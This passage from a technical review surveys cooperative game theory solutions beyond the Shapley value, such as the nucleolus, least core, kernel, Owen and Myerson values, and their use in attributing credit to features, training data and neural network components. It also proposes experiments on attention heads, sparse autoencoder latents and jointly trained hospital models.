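The researchers also reset features to their baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest absolute score. The average change in the forecast was 0.412 with the nucleolus, 0.380 with the Shapley value and 0.325 with a random order. This slightly favours the nucleolus, but the result comes from one test on one model.

An exact calculation is feasible only for up to about 20 features, so Delbianco and Tohmé tested whether a simpler game could approximate the real one. They fitted games with limited interactions to 2,000 random coalitions. Pairwise games predicted the other coalitions' values well, with an R² of up to 0.90, but the largest error in their nucleolus was 0.17 to 0.18. Adding more pairs would not have fixed this, because the nucleolus of a pairwise game is always its Shapley value. Allowing interactions among three features reduced the largest error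 to 0.018. A sample can therefore be enough to approximate the nucleolus when a game has a suitable structure, despite Yan and Procaccia's worst-case result.

Fitting only positive interactions would make the simplified game convex and its allocations easy to check. Here, the fit removed every interaction, and R² fell to 0.32. The resulting allocation was perfectly stable in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell short of a coalition's value by about 72% of the variance.

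## Why have other solutions been used so little, and which remain untried?

Game theorists have proposed many solutions besides the core, the nucleolus and the bargaining set. Some use different ideas of a fair or stable division, and others are for games in which a single number can't describe a coalition's worth.

### More solutions from game theory

The *kernel* balances complaints between pairs of players. For players i and j, take the largest excess of any coalition that contains i but not j, and compare it with the largest excess of any coalition that contains j but not i. An allocation is in the kernel if these are equal for every pair. (Strictly, this is the *prekernel*, because a player's share may fall below its stand-alone worth.)

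In the patient game, the Shapley value (6, 6, 4) fails this test. Among coalitions that include heart rate but not the Celsius reading, the largest shortfall is 6 points: heart rate and the Fahrenheit reading together receive 6 points less than their coalition is worth. Among coalitions that include the Celsius reading but not heart rate, the largest shortfall is 4. The least-core allocation (5, 5, 6) makes both shortfalls 5. The nucleolus is always in the kernel, and Delbianco and Tohmé note that the two coincide in convex games.

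John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced *stable sets* in 1944. One allocation *dominates* another if every member of some coalition gets more in the first than in the second, and the coalition is worth enough to give its members those larger shares. In a stable set, no allocation dominates another, and every allocation outside the set is dominated by one inside it. In the glove game, one stable set contains every division that pays the two left-glove owners equally, from $0 to $6 each. Another contains every division that pays one particular left-glove owner nothing. An analyst would have to choose a stable set and then an allocation within it. Deng and Papadimitriou point out that there may be no general algorithm for deciding whether a game has a stable set.

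The *τ-value*, which Stef Tijs introduced in 1981, is a compromise between the most and the least that each player can claim. A player's maximum claim is its leave-one-out contribution. Its minimum claim is the largest amount that any coalition containing it would have left after giving the other members their maximum claims. The τ-value is the efficient allocation on the straight line between the minimum and maximum claims. In the pairs game, the maximum claims are 12, 12 and 8, and the minimum claims are all 0. The maximum claims add up to twice the total, so each player gets half of its maximum claim, which gives (6, 6, 4).

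The patient game has no τ-value because its maximum claims of 0, 0 and 6 add up to less than the 16 points available. Redundant features often lower leave-one-out scores in this way, so the τ-value would be undefined for many models.

In a *game with externalities*, a coalition's worth depends on how the other players are grouped. For example, if groups of data sellers train competing models, one group may earn less when its rivals pool their data. In a game with *non-transferable worth*, players can't transfer their gains to one another. Hospitals that train a joint model each want it to be accurate for their own patients, and one hospital can't transfer any of its accuracy to another.

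*Coalition-formation models* describe which groups will form. In a *hedonic game*, each player has preferences over the groups it could join. A division into groups is stable if no set of players would all prefer to form a new group together.

### Where researchers have used each solution

The table leaves out the Shapley value and leave-one-out, which are common in all three areas. "Established" means several research groups have used a solution and software for it exists. "None found" means one or two literature searches found no published use. "Not searched" means published uses may exist, but no search was done.

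| Solution | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other semivalues, such as Banzhaf | Established | Established | A few papers |
| Owen value | Established | A few papers | None found |
| Myerson value | A few papers | None found | None found |
| Least core | A few papers | A few papers | None found |
| Nucleolus | A few papers | One paper, with an approximation | None found |
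| Bargaining set | One paper | Not searched | Not searched |
| Kernel | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Stable sets | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| τ-value | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Externalities or non-transferable worth | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Coalition formation | Not searched | Not searched | One paper |

For features, the Owen value is most common in image explanations, where it also reduces computation. *ShapBPT* (2026), which groups pixels to suit each image, gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. Calculating the Owen value for a player in the group of two takes eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for the Shapley value. The Myerson value appears mainly in work on graphs and molecules, such as *GStarX* and *TN-SHAP-G*. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) shows that the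 unrestricted form of C-Shapley, a method for structured data, equals the Myerson value if unconnected groups of features have separate, additive effects.

For training data, *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) uses the Owen value when organisations each contribute a set of examples. An organisation's score is the sum of its examples' Owen values. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) values the nodes of a graph, including unlabelled ones. Its method builds on the Winter value, which extends the Owen value to groups within groups. Delbianco and Tohmé suggest applying their methods to training examples but tested them only on features.

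Much less work applies other solutions to model components such as neurons. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, scored neurons with a version of the Banzhaf value that includes each of the other neurons with probability d instead of 1/2. To choose d, they removed neurons at random in two rounds and found the removal rate at which the network's outputs varied most. A well-chosen d avoids a problem with Neuron Shapley, which gives most of its weight to networks missing too many neurons to work. They report a better trade-off between size and accuracy than existing pruning methods on networks including LeNet5 and AlexNet.

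*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) applied a hedonic game to three language models fine-tuned to judge how well a document matches a search query. The game treats each neuron as a player that prefers groups containing the neurons with which it has the highest *affinity*. The algorithm samples possible groups and looks for a division of the neurons that few of those groups would leave under these preferences. On new types of data, removing one of the resulting groups lowered performance three to five times as much as removing a group found by ordinary clustering.

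One of the paper's two affinity measures has a problem, though. For neurons i and j, it is

$$-\left[v(N\setminus\{i,j\})-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N)\right]$$

averaged over inputs, with v as the model's output. The paper says that positive values indicate synergy, but this formula gives positive values to duplicates. In the patient game, the two temperature readings would have an affinity of −(0 − 16 − 16 + 16) = 16, while the Celsius reading and heart rate would have an affinity of 0. Groups chosen this way could therefore be sets of backups, whose joint removal would also do unusual harm. The other measure, which compares the neurons' weights and activations, doesn't have this problem.

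The closest work to computing Owen or Myerson values for components treats whole language-model agents as players. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compare leave-one-out, Shapley, Owen and Myerson values for teams of about five agents. The Myerson value equals the Shapley value when every agent can communicate with every other, so it adds information only when communication is restricted, such as when all messages go through one organiser.

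Attention heads in a transformer are also almost fully connected, because each head can pass information to every head in later layers. Only coalitions whose heads are all in the same layer would split into unconnected parts, so the Myerson value would usually be close to the Shapley value. It could differ more if the links came from a sparse circuit.

### Explanations for the Shapley value's dominance

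*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between such rules as an understudied problem. The Shapley value's dominance has several plausible explanations, which the pattern in the table helps to test.

One argument against solutions based on stability is that stability means nothing for features, because a feature can't leave a coalition. Il Idrissi and colleagues warn that several central ideas from game theory may be irrelevant or misleading for interpreting models. Delbianco and Tohmé reply that a coalition's objection can be read as a complaint that a group of features has received too little credit. In their retail model, the group made up of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel is the most under-credited under the nucleolus, the Shapley value and a rescaled summary of TreeSHAP scores.

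Such a complaint can help an analyst find groups to examine more closely, but it doesn't prove that a group should get more credit. In the patient game, there is a complaint for any temperature reading that gets less than 10 points, yet giving 10 to both would count the same information twice. The bargaining set handles this better than the core because an objection on behalf of either reading can be met by a counter-objection on behalf of the other.

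The least core is rare even in data valuation, where the people who supply training data can leave, so players' inability to leave also can't be the main reason it is used so little.

Another explanation is that some solutions give many answers or none. The least core always exists but can contain many allocations, so an analyst has to know to use a further rule to choose one. The nucleolus always gives a single answer. In Kera and colleagues' artificial games, with every coalition available, the Shapley value scored 0.79 out of 1 for detecting harmful players, and the first least-core allocation that the solver returned scored 0.83. The minimum-norm rule and the approximate nucleolus both scored 1.00. An analyst who accepts the first allocation from a linear-programming solver therefore gets little of the benefit.

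The difficulty of computation is a stronger explanation, at least for large games. A random sample of coalitions can give a good estimate of the Shapley value but miss the one coalition that determines the least core. This problem hardly matters for small games. Delbianco and Tohmé calculated every coalition value in their retail game, and then the nucleolus, in about a minute on an ordinary computer. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't explain why no study of a small circuit seems to have tried the least core or the nucleolus.

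Software probably helps the Shapley value too. The SHAP package includes the Owen value, which is one of the few alternatives in regular use for features. But developers may also add methods because people already want them. The Owen value has been documented less well than it has been implemented. *ShapBPT* reports finding no published formulation of the Owen approximation for nested groups, so it includes one. Stability concepts are becoming easier to try, since shapiq's *Game Theoretic Concepts* now includes examples for the core and the egalitarian least core.

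A researcher who uses the Shapley value can also cite a uniqueness theorem based on familiar axioms instead of defending a less familiar rule. Other solutions have uniqueness theorems too, so this advantage comes partly from familiarity.

Standard tests can't detect some of the improvements that other rules offer. In a *deletion test*, researchers remove features in order of their scores and measure how much the prediction changes. For Delbianco and Tohmé's phone-price model, the nucleolus, SHAP and LIME all score 0.980 on this test, compared with 0.666 for random orders. The three methods rank the features identically but give the main camera 6.7%, 12.6% and 14.8% of the credit. A deletion test uses only the ranking, so it can't show which percentage is best. To test the sizes of the scores, researchers need models for which they already know the right division, or a practical decision that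 depends on those sizes.

The choice of value function may also matter more than the choice of rule. Lu and colleagues tested teams with an organiser on PlanCraft, a planning task based on Minecraft, and scored how evenly credit was shared among the agents, with 1 meaning equally. The score was 0.58 when they removed absent agents and 0.93 when they gave them a different language model instead. But leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well as rules that average over many coalitions, with 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation.

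The choice of rule still matters when groups of three or more players interact strongly, as they do in Delbianco and Tohmé's retail game. But where interactions involve only pairs, replacing the Shapley value with the nucleolus gains nothing.

Researchers also have little evidence that a different rule would help them. Kera and colleagues, who favour the least core, say that its practical advantages over the Shapley value are not yet fully understood. They point out that existing experiments use general tasks, such as valuing data and correcting labels, rather than tasks that require finding players that do harm in rare contexts. This lack of evidence, together with the difficulty of sampling, is the most convincing explanation for the pattern in the table.

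### The least core for attention heads

The most promising untried use is to find attention heads that help a damaged network but harm the full one. Two heads in GPT-2 Small are plausible candidates. They normally make the right name less likely, but their effect changes when the Name Mover heads are missing. If such heads do less harm in a damaged network than in the full one, their marginal contribution falls as the network becomes more complete. Nagarajan and colleagues assume this pattern when they prove that the Shapley value can give a player more credit than the least core does.

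The least core caps a head's share at its leave-one-out contribution plus the least-core value, ε*, so it is informative about a harmful head only if the harm is large compared with ε*. If removing a head raises performance by 2 points and ε* is 5, as in the patient game, the head could still get as much as 3 points of credit. Backup heads tend to raise ε*, so this method could miss harmful heads in a network with a lot of redundancy.

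An experiment could use the 15 heads that Saurez and colleagues consider critical to the name task. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) describes a simple way to build the game, using a gate to switch each head on or off. The value function could be the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names. With 100 prompts, measuring all 32,768 coalitions would take about 3.3 million short runs, which is feasible for such a small model.

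Researchers could first screen for heads worth testing with the rule Nagarajan and colleagues used in their image experiments. They kept an image region only if its average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, and if its effect had the expected sign in at least 60% of the sampled contexts of each kind.

Researchers with the full table of values can look up harmful groups of heads, so the least core would have to prove useful with less information. They could give each method the same number of coalition values, such as 1,000, and test how well it finds the groups whose removal improves performance most. The comparison should include estimated Shapley values, removal of each head and each of the 105 pairs, and a search that repeatedly removes the most harmful remaining head. For the least core, researchers could use constraint generation, as Harris and colleagues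 did for documents, because random sampling often misses the coalitions that reveal harm.

The least core would pass the test if it found harmful groups of components that the other methods missed, and if removing those groups also improved performance on new prompts. It might fail only because the model contains no such groups, so researchers should repeat the test on a network with a known one. They could add two components that can each switch off a useful head alone, so that the head works again only if both are removed.

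### Owen values for split latents

The Owen value could help when the number of components depends on an arbitrary choice. Larger sparse autoencoders often split one latent into several more specific ones. If latents are the players, splitting one can change the credit that unrelated latents receive, just as listing temperature twice changes heart rate's Shapley value from 3 to 4. The Owen value prevents this if the analyst groups exact duplicates together, but split latents are rarely exact duplicates.

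Researchers could train a small and a large autoencoder on the same layer, match each latent in the large one to the most similar latent in the small one, and group the large autoencoder's latents by their match. They would then calculate Owen values in the large autoencoder, using a game that feeds the reconstructed activation back into the model, and compare each group's total with the Shapley value of the matching latent in the small one. To limit the computation, they could start with the 15 latents in the small autoencoder that most affect the model's output on a prompt, and the latents that match them in the large one.

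The groups would be useful if their totals stayed closer to the small autoencoder's scores than totals of ordinary Shapley values did. They should also do better than random groups of the same sizes. An analyst who needs only the totals can treat each group as a single player, a simpler method that gives the same totals. Naudot and colleagues discuss this approach and warn that scores from different groupings aren't directly comparable, because each grouping defines a different game. The Owen value is worth the extra computation only if the way it divides credit within each group is also informative.

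### Hospitals that can leave

Games with non-transferable utility suit organisations that train a model together, because the organisations can actually leave the group. This idea may not be new, since research on joint training may already include such games.

Suppose eight hospitals train a joint model, and three of them have similar patients. A model trained by those three alone would be right for 90% of their patients, but the joint model is right for only 86%. The other five would reach 70% by themselves and 85% with the joint model. If v(S) is the sum of the members' percentages, the full group is worth 683, while the two separate groups are worth 270 and 350. The five could compensate the three for their loss and still be better off. If payments are impossible, the three have a reason to leave, which a game with transferable worth would not show.

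Researchers could test this by training a model for each of the 255 non-empty groups of hospitals, measuring its accuracy separately for each member, and looking for groups whose members all do better without the other hospitals. They would need to repeat the training runs, because small differences in accuracy could be noise. If such groups are common in real medical data, a single value for each coalition leaves out information that the hospitals need.
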